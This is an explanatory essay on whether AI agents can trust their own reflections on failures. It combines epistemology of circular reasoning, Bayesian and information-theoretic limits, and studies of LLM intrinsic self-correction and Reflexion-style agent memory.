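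If people had to verify a source before learning anything from it, they would need a second source to verify the first, then a third to verify the second, and the supply of sources is finite. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how this requirement leads to the ancient problem of the criterion, in which nobody can know anything because nobody can verify a first source. Reliabilists avoid the problem by holding that a source can yield knowledge before anyone has verified it. They have a strong case, since children learn by looking long before they can ask whether eyesight is reliable.

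Alston's *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) defends some circular arguments. He imagines someone who lists many beliefs based on the senses, finds that 97% of them are true, and concludes that the senses are reliable. To check a belief that there is a goldfinch outside the window, this person has to look, or ask someone else who has looked. Even if they use a camera, somebody has to see the photograph. Alston calls the argument epistemically circular because, in practice, a person who accepts the premises is already relying on the conclusion, even though the conclusion is not itself a premise. He argues that the argument can still justify its conclusion, provided that sense experience can justify particular beliefs without a prior proof of its reliability. But it cannot rationally persuade anyone who really doubts the senses.

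In a 1993 book quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alston concedes that the same defence is available for crystal balls. If gazing into a crystal ball is reliable, one can use its own record to show that it is. He says this gives people "a stone instead of bread", because those who ask about reliability want to tell trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones.

Michael Bergmann considers circularity harmful only when a person doubts the source in question. Someone who has never questioned her colour vision may come to believe it is reliable by using it, but once she has reason to doubt it, beliefs based on that vision cannot remove the doubt. According to *Epistemic circularity squared* (2006), Bergmann adds that people seldom have such doubts about their own faculties, so they seldom need a circular belief to answer them.

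Neither defence gives much reason to trust an agent's reflections. Bergmann's condition for harmless circularity fails because developers have reasons to doubt the reflections, including mistaken diagnoses like reflection B in the shop example. Alston's defence concerns what he calls basic sources. A source is basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability relies on the source itself. Perception may be basic, but a fuel gauge is not, because a driver can check the fuel level with a dipstick. Many reflections can also be checked in other ways, such as by running the project's tests or asking the shop's staff what customers saw.

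### Nozick's sensitivity condition

Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that a person knows something only if she would not believe it if it were false. Philosophers call this condition sensitivity. *Sensitivity Principle in Epistemology* (Oxford Bibliographies, 2020) lists it with a second condition, that she would believe the claim if it were true. Nozick said that a belief that meets both conditions tracks the truth.

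Roxanne's belief that the tank is full is sensitive, because if it were not full, her working gauge would show a lower level and she would not believe that it was full. Her belief that the reading matches the tank is not sensitive, because she would still hold it if the reading did not match. On Nozick's account, she can therefore know steps 1 and 2 without knowing step 3, which means rejecting closure for knowledge.

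A standard objection is that sensitivity also rules out things people plainly seem to know. *Where Sensitivity Don’t Work* (2018) credits one such case to Vogel and, later, Ernest Sosa. A woman in a tall building drops a rubbish bag down the chute and later believes it has reached the basement. The chute has always worked, and most people would say she knows where the bag is. Yet if the bag had snagged on the way down, she would still have believed it was in the basement.

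This is a good reason not to require sensitivity for all knowledge, but it doesn't justify Roxanne's conclusion that her gauge is reliable. The woman can rely on the chute because people have found earlier bags in the basement, whereas nobody has ever compared Roxanne's gauge with her tank. An agent may likewise predict from general knowledge of programming that its patch will fail. It would make the same prediction whatever the tests then showed, but the prediction can deserve trust if somebody has compared many earlier predictions with test results.

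### When agreement is evidence

Alston mentions another common argument for the senses, which is that several independent investigators usually agree on what they see. If the facts did not control their beliefs, the agreement would be hard to explain. How much agreement proves depends on what else could have produced it. Bayes' rule gives the amount:

odds after the reports = odds before × P(reports | claim true) / P(reports | claim false).

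The last fraction compares how probable the reports are if the claim is true with how probable they are if it is false. When the two probabilities are equal, the reports provide no evidence about the claim. The king is in this position because he would have heard convincing stories whether or not the claim was true.

Suppose the agent's patch for the shop starts with an even chance of being correct. Several reviewers judge it, and each is right 60% of the time, whether the patch is good or bad. One "yes" multiplies the odds that the patch is correct by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and raises the probability to 60%. Ten "yes" answers from independent reviewers multiply the odds by 1.5^10, or about 58, and raise the probability to 98%. Independent here means that, whether or not the patch is correct, one reviewer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

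If nine of the ten reviewers copy the first, all ten answer "yes" whenever the first does. The chance of that is 0.6 if the patch is correct and 0.4 if it is wrong. The ratio is again 1.5, so after ten "yes" answers the probability that the patch is correct is 60%, the same as after one.

| Ten reviewers who all answer "yes" | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the patch is correct |
|---|---|---|
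| Independent, each right 60% of the time | 58 | 98% |
| One right 60% of the time, nine copying | 1.5 | 60% |
| Independent, each right 50% of the time | 1 | 50% |
| Independent, each right 40% of the time | 0.017 | 2% |
| Each right 60% of the time, with a 10% chance that nine copied | 1.6 | 62% |

The third and fourth rows show why each reviewer must also do better than chance. If ten reviewers decide by tossing coins, their agreement is no evidence for the claim, and if they are wrong more often than right, their endorsement makes the claim less likely to be true.

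The last row is more surprising, because a 10% chance of copying removes almost all the value of the agreement. Ten independent reviewers of this quality would all approve a correct patch only about six times in a thousand, so when all ten do approve, copying is the more likely explanation.

An agent that grades the same reflection ten times can correct some of its mistakes but not others. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a slip in one grading may not recur in the next, and repetition can help to correct it. But if the model wrongly believes that a shop's product page accepts 0 as an input, all ten gradings can share that mistake. Agreement between gradings therefore doesn't show that they are correct. This is a problem for majority-vote rewards, which reward a model for giving its own most frequent answer. A second model can provide new evidence if its mistakes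 differ from the first model's, but its agreement adds little if both learned the same false belief from similar training text.

### An agent that grades its own reflections

Suppose an agent has written diagnoses of 100 failures, and its developers ask the same model whether each diagnosis is correct. With no new evidence, the model reaches the same conclusions as before and marks all 100 as correct. This is Roxanne's procedure, with the diagnosis in place of the reading and the model's conclusion about the failure in place of her belief about the tank. The score would be 100 out of 100 whether 90 of the diagnoses were right or only 40, so the developers cannot use it to distinguish the two cases.

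The argument shows only that self-grading cannot establish whether the diagnoses are reliable. Citing it as proof that reflections are unreliable goes as far beyond the evidence as advertising the perfect score. Roxanne will seldom run out of fuel by trusting her gauge, because Vogel stipulated that it works. Similarly, an agent with 90 correct diagnoses may do better on later attempts by reading them, even if nobody ever verifies one.

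Models sometimes mark their own work as wrong, so self-grading need not be a no-lose investigation. Contradictions are especially informative because they put an upper limit on accuracy. Suppose the agent explains each of the 100 failures twice, and in 40 cases the two explanations cannot both be true. At least one explanation in each of those pairs is false, so at least 40 of the 200 are false and the agent's accuracy is at most 80%. If all the pairs had agreed, its accuracy could have been anything from 0 to 100%. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Alvin Goldman made a similar point about eyesight. Inconsistencies would expose randomly unreliable vision, but they might not expose vision that was wrong in a systematic way.

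Rereading the trajectory is a better check than rereading the reflection, because the environment's output can contradict what the reflection says, such as reflection B's claim that the patch still crashes. The model must still read the output correctly, much as someone must look at the photograph from Alston's camera, but developers can test that ability separately on logs whose contents they know. If the trajectory doesn't show what caused the failure, the model has to rely on the same judgement that produced the diagnosis.

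Developers can do better than self-grading by checking a random sample of the diagnoses. They could choose 20 of the 100, restore the code in each case and try the change that the agent says would have worked. If 18 of the 20 changes worked, the exact 95% interval for the agent's success rate on such claims would run from about 68% to 99%. That range is wide, but it excludes a success rate of 40%, which a perfect score from the agent itself could not do.

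## Revising an answer with no new information

A model cannot confirm that a reflection is reliable by rereading it, but it might still improve the reflection by rewriting it. Researchers have mostly studied such revision using questions with known answers. The model answers a question, reviews its answer and then answers again. This is called intrinsic self-correction if the model gets no feedback except its own. The second answer can be better or worse than the first, and how good it can get depends partly on whether the model already had the necessary facts.

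### Early gains that needed the answer key

By 2023, several teams had reported that language models improved their answers by reviewing them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of these results, including Shinn and colleagues' results with Reflexion, had relied on the answer key. After each attempt, a program compared the model's answer with the correct one and prompted the model to revise only wrong answers. Correct answers were never revised, so revision could raise the score but not lower it.

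Huang and colleagues repeated this procedure, then ran it again without the answer key and let the model decide whether to keep its answer. In each round the model reviewed its previous answer, described any problems and answered again. The tests included GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge).

| Model and test | First answer | Revised with the answer key | Revised twice without it |
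|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Knowing from the answer key which answers are wrong can produce large gains almost by itself. CommonSenseQA offers five options per question, and GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of the questions wrong at first. Trying up to two of the other options at random on each of those questions would correct half of them on average. This would raise the score to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached. Guessing cannot explain the gain on GSM8K, where the answers are numbers, but a second calculation may come out right simply because the model's working varies between attempts.

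Without the key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it did change an answer, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one. Huang and colleagues suggest that the sharp drop on CommonSenseQA happened because the wrong options often look relevant, so a request to find problems pushes the model towards one of them. The wording of the request matters. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct, its GSM8K score fell by only half a percentage point in the first round, or one question out of 200.

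Huang and colleagues also found that some gains came from a poor first prompt. In one earlier experiment, a model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the request for feedback made clear that it had to use all of them. When they repeated the experiment, revision raised the share of concepts used from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the full instruction in the first prompt, the first text used 81.8% of the concepts, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

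Revision also takes extra computation, which could be used to generate new answers instead. On GSM8K, three copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% after debating their answers for two rounds, which produced nine responses in total. A majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%. The vote only selects an answer, whereas training a model to agree with its own majority carries further risks.

### How much information a narrative can carry

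The experiments with and without the answer key compare a model that receives outside information with one that does not. Information theory sets a limit on what the second can achieve. Suppose an agent writes a narrative N about an outcome S, using only a record X. The record includes its trajectory and whatever general knowledge the model's weights contain. The mutual information I(S;X) is the average amount, in bits, by which learning X reduces uncertainty about S. The data processing inequality states that

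I(S;N) ≤ I(S;X).

To see why, add up what X and N together reveal about S, starting once from X and once from N:

I(S;X) + I(S;N | X) = I(S;N) + I(S;X | N).

The second term on the left is the information N adds about S for someone who already has X. It is zero because the agent wrote N from X alone. The last term on the right is the information X adds about S for someone who already has N. It cannot be negative, so I(S;N) cannot exceed I(S;X). This holds even though language models choose words partly at random, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) states the inequality for both random and deterministic processing.

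Suppose the shop's tests had let the agent's patch through, and products without reviews showed zero stars for an hour. Let S be whether a customer left because of this. The agent's log shows only whether anyone opened an affected page. Suppose someone does in half of such hours, and a customer leaves in half of the hours with a visit. Before reading the log, the agent should put the chance of a lost customer at 25%, which is 0.81 bits of uncertainty. If the log shows no visit, no uncertainty remains. If it shows a visit, the chance is 50%, which is one bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so the log provides 0.31 bits of information about S, and a narrative written from the log cannot provide more.

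An agent that writes "I drove a customer away" after every hour with a visit will be wrong half the time. Rewriting the sentence with more detail or anguish will not change that, but checking the shop's orders or asking customers might. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) likewise includes background knowledge in the inputs that limit what processing can yield, and lists observation, intervention and independent verification as ways to get more information.

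The inequality applies to averages over many cases, so a single narrative can still be true by luck. It also compares a narrative with the record, not with an earlier draft, so an agent can improve on its first narrative by rereading its log. An agent that rereads only the narrative cannot reliably recover what was left out, such as the death missing from the story of Mopgar's crisis-support agent.

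### When further thinking helps anyway

In one GSM8K problem, Christina is planning a party and has invited 16 friends. She needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests will not come, and each bag costs $2. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the four absent guests, then multiplied the remaining 12 by 0.75, which counted the absences twice and gave $18. When Huang and colleagues asked it to find problems with its answer, it identified the mistake and corrected the total to $24.

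The model learned nothing new between the two answers. But the question determines the answer, so the record already contained all the information needed, and the model had failed to use it the first time. The data processing inequality therefore sets no useful limit on revision in mathematics, because it treats a fact as available if a reader with unlimited computing power could work it out. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates this with encryption. An encrypted message and its plain text contain the same information in this sense, but a person can read only the plain text. Decrypting the message makes it far more useful without adding information.

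Checking an answer can also be easier than producing one. In Boolean satisfiability, the task is to set each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that every clause holds. With 20 variables there are more than a million combinations, but checking a proposed combination takes only one pass through the clauses. A model may therefore catch a mistake that it could not reliably avoid making.

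The information argument matters most for contingent facts, those that could have gone either way as far as the record shows. An agent that missed the zero stars in its trajectory may find them on a second reading, but the trajectory does not establish whether a customer left. For such questions, *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) says, "No amount of processing is a substitute for having sufficient, salient data."

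### People and models revising under the same conditions

If models often fail to improve their answers, one would like to know whether people do any better. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, gave both the same two-pass task. In the first pass, a person or model answered a question. In the second, they saw the question again together with an earlier answer, and could keep or change it. There were three kinds of question:

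- Film ratings: guess from the text of a review how many points out of ten the reviewer gave the film. The score is the mean squared error, so lower is better.
- Mathematics: given a problem and a chosen answer, which may be wrong, pick which of four explanations leads to that answer.
- Time: answer a question about the order or timing of events in a text.

| Reviser | Film ratings (error) | Mathematics (accuracy) | Time (accuracy) |
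|---|---|---|---|
| People, on average | 2.431 → 1.997 | 83.0% → 88.0% | 38.2% → 40.0% |
| Mistral Large | 1.764 → 1.855 | 75.0% → 74.3% | 45.6% → 46.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.011 → 2.242 | 77.6% → 77.5% | 49.2% → 48.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.594 → 2.058 | 82.9% → 81.5% | 53.6% → 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.760 → 2.021 | 80.1% → 78.7% | 52.8% → 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.786 → 1.937 | 94.8% → 95.3% | 53.6% → 52.0% |

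People reduced their error on film ratings by 17.8%, while every model got worse, by between 5.1% and 29.2%. In mathematics the models hardly changed. Tao and colleagues also had the models answer a second time without seeing their first answers. On film ratings, all five did significantly worse when they revised than when they started again. On the other two tasks, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed a significant difference. It did slightly worse in mathematics and slightly better on the time questions when it revised, although Tao and colleagues write that no model improved significantly.

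The human advantage is smaller than it looks. On film ratings, people started with the largest error, and their revised answers were still less accurate than the first answers of every model except Llama. Part of the models' loss came from the prompt, which presented the earlier answer as "another annotator's", even when it was the model's own, and asked whether the model agreed. When Tao and colleagues told the models to change an answer only if they found a specific error, the models revised much less and lost less accuracy, though they still lost some. The human averages may also include people who revised someone else's answer, since the paper's figures for agreement among annotators do, so some of the improvement could come from seeing a second opinion.

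Tao and colleagues attribute the models' failure to a lack of external information, but people improved without any new information about the film. Two people can write much the same review and give 7 and 8, so there is a limit to how well anyone can guess a reviewer's rating. The human gain shows that first guesses can fall short of that limit. The data processing inequality therefore does not predict the models' failure, which is a finding about these models and prompts.

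The paper reports a "negative information gain" for the models on film ratings. The figure is a change in cross-entropy, which measures how surprising the correct answer is given the model's predictions. Unlike mutual information, this change can be negative. If a model gives the correct answer in eight of ten runs before revision and in seven of ten afterwards, the gain is log₂(0.7/0.8), or about −0.19 bits. This is the drop in accuracy expressed in bits, and Tao and colleagues acknowledge that it is not separate evidence. It also doesn't measure how much information an answer carries about the true rating. A model that always rated films exactly three points too low would have a large error, but anyone who knew this could recover the true ratings.

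In an appendix, Tao and colleagues repeat the mathematics task five times with two later OpenAI models. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 96.78% to 96.36%, and GPT-5.2's from 84.21% to 83.14%, losses of about three and eight questions out of 709. GPT-5-mini had only about 23 mistakes to fix, so it could not have improved much. The appendix does not cover film ratings, so it doesn't show whether the later models would also get worse at those.

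In a further experiment, Tao and colleagues separated finding a mistake from fixing it by telling each model whether its mathematics answer was right or wrong, but not what the right answer was. Picking at random from the other three options would fix a third of the wrong answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did somewhat better, at 37% and 41%, and GPT-4o did about as well as chance. Mistral Large and Llama fixed only about 17%. All five kept at least 97% of their right answers, so the feedback helped the weaker models mainly by stopping them from changing right answers to wrong ones.

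Even when a model is shown the correct answer, it may not write a useful reflection. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) showed small models their own failed reasoning and the correct answer, then asked them to write hints that did not reveal the answer. When the models retried the failed questions with these hints, accuracy rose by 4.4% on average, and longer hints tended to go with smaller gains. The models retried only questions they had got wrong, so accuracy could not fall, and some of the gain may come from having another try.

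### Answers fixed and answers broken

In Tao and colleagues' mathematics task, models revised wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones, and still gained almost nothing. Part of the reason is that they had many more right answers to lose. Tianzhu Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, expresses this in a formula. Let a be the model's accuracy before revision, f the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and b the share of right answers that it breaks. Then

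change in accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × b.

Zhang's results for Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages, show how this works. The model first got 2,921 questions right and 349 wrong. Revision fixed 122 of the wrong answers and broke 159 of the right ones, so f is 0.3496 and b is 0.0544. The change in accuracy is

0.1067 × 0.3496 − 0.8933 × 0.0544 = 0.0373 − 0.0486 = −0.0113,

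a loss of 1.1 percentage points, even though the model fixed more than a third of its mistakes and spoiled only about one right answer in 18.

Setting the change to zero gives the break-even accuracy, f/(f + b), which is 86.5% for Llama-3.1-70B. Revision would have helped a model with the same f and b that started below this level, but Llama-3.1-70B started at 89.3%. The table applies the same calculation to other results from Zhang.

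| Model and test | Accuracy before | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Break-even accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92% | +6.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 94% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | −1.1 |
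| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5% | 27.3% | 2.5% | 91% | −0.3 |

The two Llama models fixed the same share of their mistakes. The smaller one changed right answers to wrong ones at more than three times the larger one's rate, but it still gained 25.5 points because so few of its initial answers were right.

Repeating the revision does not get around this limit. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if f and b stay the same in every round, accuracy moves towards the break-even level from above or below. The paper's predictions from a single round closely matched the accuracy over five rounds. If an answer key protects the right answers, b is zero and accuracy approaches 100% as long as the model fixes some mistakes in each round. This helps to explain why the early experiments looked so promising.

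### Which tasks and models benefit

Zhang found that revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test. It did so in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, where models judge whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. Zhang could check complete answer-by-answer records for only two of these cases, so the totals are less certain than the individual examples suggest.

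The largest gains need particular care, because a low starting score can come from a poor first attempt. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured 81.6% accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, compared with 17.4% in Zhang's experiment. That gap is too large to be explained by their small sample of about 100 questions. Even after revision, Zhang's version of the model reached only 43%, far below what it could apparently do in one attempt with a better setup.

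Tie and colleagues compared many revision methods in a benchmark called CorrectBench. Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and rewrites its own answer, raised the average GSM8K score from 86.5% to 91.7%, but asking the models to reason step by step in a single attempt gave 92.0%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Self-Refine raised the average from 18.6% to 40.7%, and step-by-step reasoning did not help. The initial 18.6% is below the 25% expected from random guessing if the questions had GPQA's usual four options, so something other than a lack of knowledge probably lowered the score.

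In CorrectBench, Reflexion lowered the average GSM8K score by 18.8 points without external tools but raised it by 3.4 points with them. Gains were small for DeepSeek-V3, which already did well on its first attempt. Tie and colleagues suggest that reasoning models, whose training prepares them for multi-step problems, already do much of the checking before they answer.

The best evidence that unaided revision can work comes from tasks whose answers are easy to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 234 satisfiability problems. Revision raised Mistral Large's accuracy from 34.6% to 65.0%, Claude Haiku 4.5's from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. Claude Haiku fixed about three quarters of its mistakes and changed none of its right answers to wrong ones. When b is zero, as it was here, every corrected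 mistake raises accuracy, whatever the model's initial accuracy.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, revising also raised DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy, from 13.5% to 20.0%. But the model corrected only 17% of its wrong answers and changed 63% of its right answers to wrong ones. At these rates, revising would not help a model whose initial accuracy was about 22% or higher.

Stav and colleagues then had two other models rate 23 kinds of reasoning problem by how easy they are to check and how much reasoning they need. Average gains tended to be larger for problems rated higher on either measure, with rank correlations of 0.65 for ease of checking and 0.54 for reasoning. Logic puzzles gained 16.2 points, while film recommendations lost 4.3. One exception was geometric shapes, which were rated as needing a lot of reasoning but lost 2.1 points. They did not compare revision with a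 vote among independent answers, so it is unclear whether revision was the best use of the extra computation.

When an agent reflects on a failure, these results suggest asking it to recheck claims it can compare with the record, such as what the patch returned or what the product page requires. Zhang also found that prompts that pushed models to change their answers introduced more errors than they corrected. A request that presumes a mistake, such as asking an agent what it regrets, could plausibly do the same.

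An agent cannot work out its own break-even accuracy by grading itself, so developers have to estimate f and b from cases with known answers. Zhang used such cases to train a gate, a separate program that decides from the first answer whether to ask for a revision. Revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ from 80.8% to 72.3%, but with the gate it reached 86.0%. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the records do not confirm that the gate's training and test questions were always separate. Even if they were, training the gate required known answers, so developers who wanted one for claims about harm to customers would first have to find out what had happened to the customers in many past cases.

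## Reflections stored as memory after failed attempts

An agent that retries a task can learn more than a model that only rereads its answer, because the agent gets new feedback from the environment. Many agents therefore write a reflection after a failure and read it before they retry. A correct reflection can keep the agent from repeating a mistake, but a false one can mislead every later attempt, even when feedback from the environment continues to contradict it.

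### How Reflexion works

Many of these agents follow the design that Shinn and colleagues introduced in Reflexion:

1. The actor, a language model, attempts the task and produces a trajectory.
2. The evaluator judges the attempt. Depending on the task, it is a short program or another call to a language model.
3. If the attempt failed, a language model reads the trajectory, the verdict and any earlier reflections, and writes a new reflection in the first person.
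4. The program adds this reflection to a memory that usually holds only the last one to three, so that the prompt stays within the length the model can read.
5. The environment returns to its starting state, and the actor tries the same task again with the stored reflections in its prompt.

The cycle repeats until the evaluator accepts an attempt or the agent runs out of tries.

One of Shinn and colleagues' examples comes from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It took the mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, walked to desk 2 and tried twice to use the lamp there, but each time the environment returned "Nothing happens". In its reflection, the agent blamed the failure on looking for the mug before the lamp, and noted that the lamp was on desk 1. On the next attempt it went to desk 1, again picked up the mug first, then switched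 on the lamp and succeeded. The reflection was wrong about the order, but it helped because it correctly recorded where the lamp was.

### What tells the agent that it failed

| Test | Sign of failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | The environment does not report completion, and a fixed rule detects a loop or more than 30 actions | 130 of 134 tasks solved |
| HotpotQA (questions answered from Wikipedia) | The answer does not match the answer key | GPT-4 rose from 39% to 51% |
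| HumanEval (short Python functions) | The code fails tests that the model wrote | 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone |

The HumanEval result was the best published at the time. The agent runs its code in a real interpreter and sees what the code does, but the model writes the tests itself, so wrong code can pass if the model has misunderstood the task. Of the programs that passed these tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, a similar benchmark. Reflexion scored 77.1% on MBPP, below the 80.1% that GPT-4 scored without it.

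Shinn and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed, on 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. It solved 52% with reflections but no tests, 60% with tests but no reflections, and 68% with both. Each eight-point difference is only four problems, so chance may explain some of it. But the pattern suggests that reflections help when the model has test results to explain, and that without test results it tends to break working code.

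Reflexion still helps newer models. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compared it with ReAct, an agent that alternates between written reasoning and actions but keeps no memory between tasks. The comparison used three open models, including Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 4, on three benchmarks. Reflexion scored higher in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, averaging 52.9% to ReAct's 40.6%.

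### Reflections that stop changing

An average can hide tasks on which the stored reflections did no good. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, looked for such tasks in public logs of Reflexion running on GPT-3.5. For each task they calculated a Reflection Repetition Rate,

RRR = (later reflections that nearly copy an earlier one) / (all reflections after the first).

Dixit and colleagues call an agent's memory frozen when at least half of its reflections after the first are near copies. Two reflections count as near copies if a text-matching program scores their similarity at 0.85 or more. For example, if an agent writes five reflections and three of the last four are near copies, the rate is 0.75 and the memory is frozen.

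Of the 134 ALFWorld tasks, 50 needed at least one reflection, and in 16 of these the memory froze. The agent took 7.6 trials on average to solve the frozen tasks and 1.5 to solve the others. Part of this difference comes from how freezing is measured, because an agent that succeeds after one reflection never writes a second one that could repeat the first.

In the 16 frozen tasks, none of the 121 reflections named the object the task was about, which was more worrying than the repetition. One agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. All 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, although the environment restated the mug task at the start of every attempt. Dixit and colleagues call this memory confabulation, after the psychological term for false memories that people sincerely report.

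To find out whether the memories did harm, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks, wiping the memory before each attempt. The agent solved two tasks on the first trial, where it had needed seven and eight trials with its reflections. It did not solve the other 14 within ten trials, and the researchers conclude that these were beyond its ability with or without memory.

They trace the false reflections to feedback that consists only of "pass" or "fail". Like "rejected" in the shop example, this feedback does not show which of many steps went wrong, so a model that has to explain the failure guesses a plausible cause.

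This is a good explanation for a wrong diagnosis, but not for the mistake about the tomato. The task description named the object, so the agent should not have needed any detail about the failed step to identify it.

### Gaps in the evidence for harm

Dixit and colleagues write that the original agent solved none of the 16 tasks within ten trials. But their table lists the number of trials it took to solve each one, and 12 of the 16 numbers, which also produce the average of 7.6, are below ten. If the table is correct, ten tasks that the agent had solved within ten trials with memory went unsolved after the researchers wiped it, so memory would have helped on ten tasks and hurt on two. The old and new runs may have differed in other ways, so these figures do not establish whether memory helped overall.

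The meaning of "one trial" is also unclear for the two tasks that improved. If the agent succeeded on its first attempt, the result is not evidence against memory, because Reflexion's memory is also empty at that point. The paper's counts of reflections suggest that the agent succeeded on its second attempt. If so, the comparison is fair, but it depends on only two tasks.

Dixit and colleagues' definition would count a reflection as confabulated for failing to name the target object, even if the reflection said nothing false. For example, "I should have checked the drawers before the shelves" mentions no target but may be true. In the tomato case and five other tasks they identify, a different object did replace the right one, but the figure of 121 does not show how many reflections contained a falsehood.

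Zero out of 121 is surprising, even as a count of omissions, because the agent eventually solved these tasks, according to the table. Dixit and colleagues took the correct objects from the task file names. If they had matched some files with the wrong log entries, they would see reflections about other objects followed by success. Comparing the task description in each log with the file name would show whether this happened.

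### Pointing out the failed steps

To remedy this, Dixit and colleagues use a program that searches the trajectory for actions that got the response "Nothing happens" or that the agent kept repeating. The program adds these actions to the reflection prompt, with instructions for the model to explain them and not to invent its own interpretation. With this change, 134 of 156 reflections (86%) named the right object, and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. The agent still solved only three of the 16 tasks.

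The rise to 86% partly reflects the wording of the new prompt, which restates the task and asks for the exact objects. The program only makes evidence already in the trajectory harder to overlook, but that can be enough for the agent to solve a task. In the one additional task it solved, the agent had been following a search plan for a different room. After the prompt showed that its action had had no effect, it looked for another lamp and succeeded.

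A newer model, GPT-4o-mini, named the correct object in all 142 reflections it wrote without the remedy, but solved only two of the tasks. In one case, it wrote its actions in the style of its numbered reflections, and the environment could not interpret them as commands.

### Pass or fail compared with detailed feedback

Dixit and colleagues base their claim about feedback mainly on a comparison between benchmarks. They report frozen memory in 32% of cases on ALFWorld, 82% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 46% on HotpotQA, and they class all three as giving pass-or-fail feedback. On HumanEval, where the agent sees which test failed, the figure was 17% (4 of 23 problems).

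The HotpotQA figure of 0.059 does not belong in this comparison because it is a correction rate, while the figures from the other benchmarks are repetition rates. According to the text, it measures how often a wrong answer became right from one trial to the next, and the 46% are questions the agent never answered correctly. If 46% of the questions had repetition rates of at least 0.5, the average repetition rate would have to be at least 0.23.

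The difference between ALFWorld and HumanEval is small enough to be chance, and although the difference between WebShop and HumanEval is too large for that, shopping and programming differ in much more than their feedback. When Dixit and colleagues applied their remedy to the four frozen HumanEval problems, the agent solved two of them, as before. The average repetition rate fell only because the agent solved two problems immediately and wrote no reflections about them. On the other two, the rate rose from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.50 to 1.00.

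*Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by changing only the feedback and keeping the model and tasks the same. It tests ACE, a system from *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025). After each batch of training tasks, ACE's model adds short lessons to a list called a playbook, and it reads the whole list on later tasks. The model was Qwen3.8-27B, and the tasks came from AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps.

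When the model saw only whether each task had passed, it wrote a rule that, at the end of a task, it should "always pass a concrete, non-empty string literal as the answer argument", but many AppWorld tasks require no answer. With rules like this one in its prompt, the model gave an answer on 69.0% of those tasks, compared with 37.5% without them. When the model could see which tests had failed, it wrote no such rule.

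In ACE, the model also labels the lessons it used as helpful or harmful. It labelled this rule helpful 123 times and never harmful. Every task ends with the step that the rule governs, so the rule was also present whenever the agent succeeded. The model had no results from the same attempts without the rule to compare against.

Detailed feedback prevented this mistake, but playbooks written with it could still lower the score. The model scored 78.4 without a playbook. With three playbooks written using detailed feedback on the same tasks in different orders, it scored 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0. All three playbooks written with pass-or-fail feedback lowered the score, one of them by 69.6 points.

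### How errors persist in newer systems

Some false beliefs prevent the agent from finding the evidence against them. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that wrongly concludes that a web service always returns an error with a certain setting. The agent stops using the setting and never sees it work. An agent that wrongly believed a broken setting worked would soon get an error message. False warnings may therefore last longer than false recommendations, which is a particular problem for memories made from failures.

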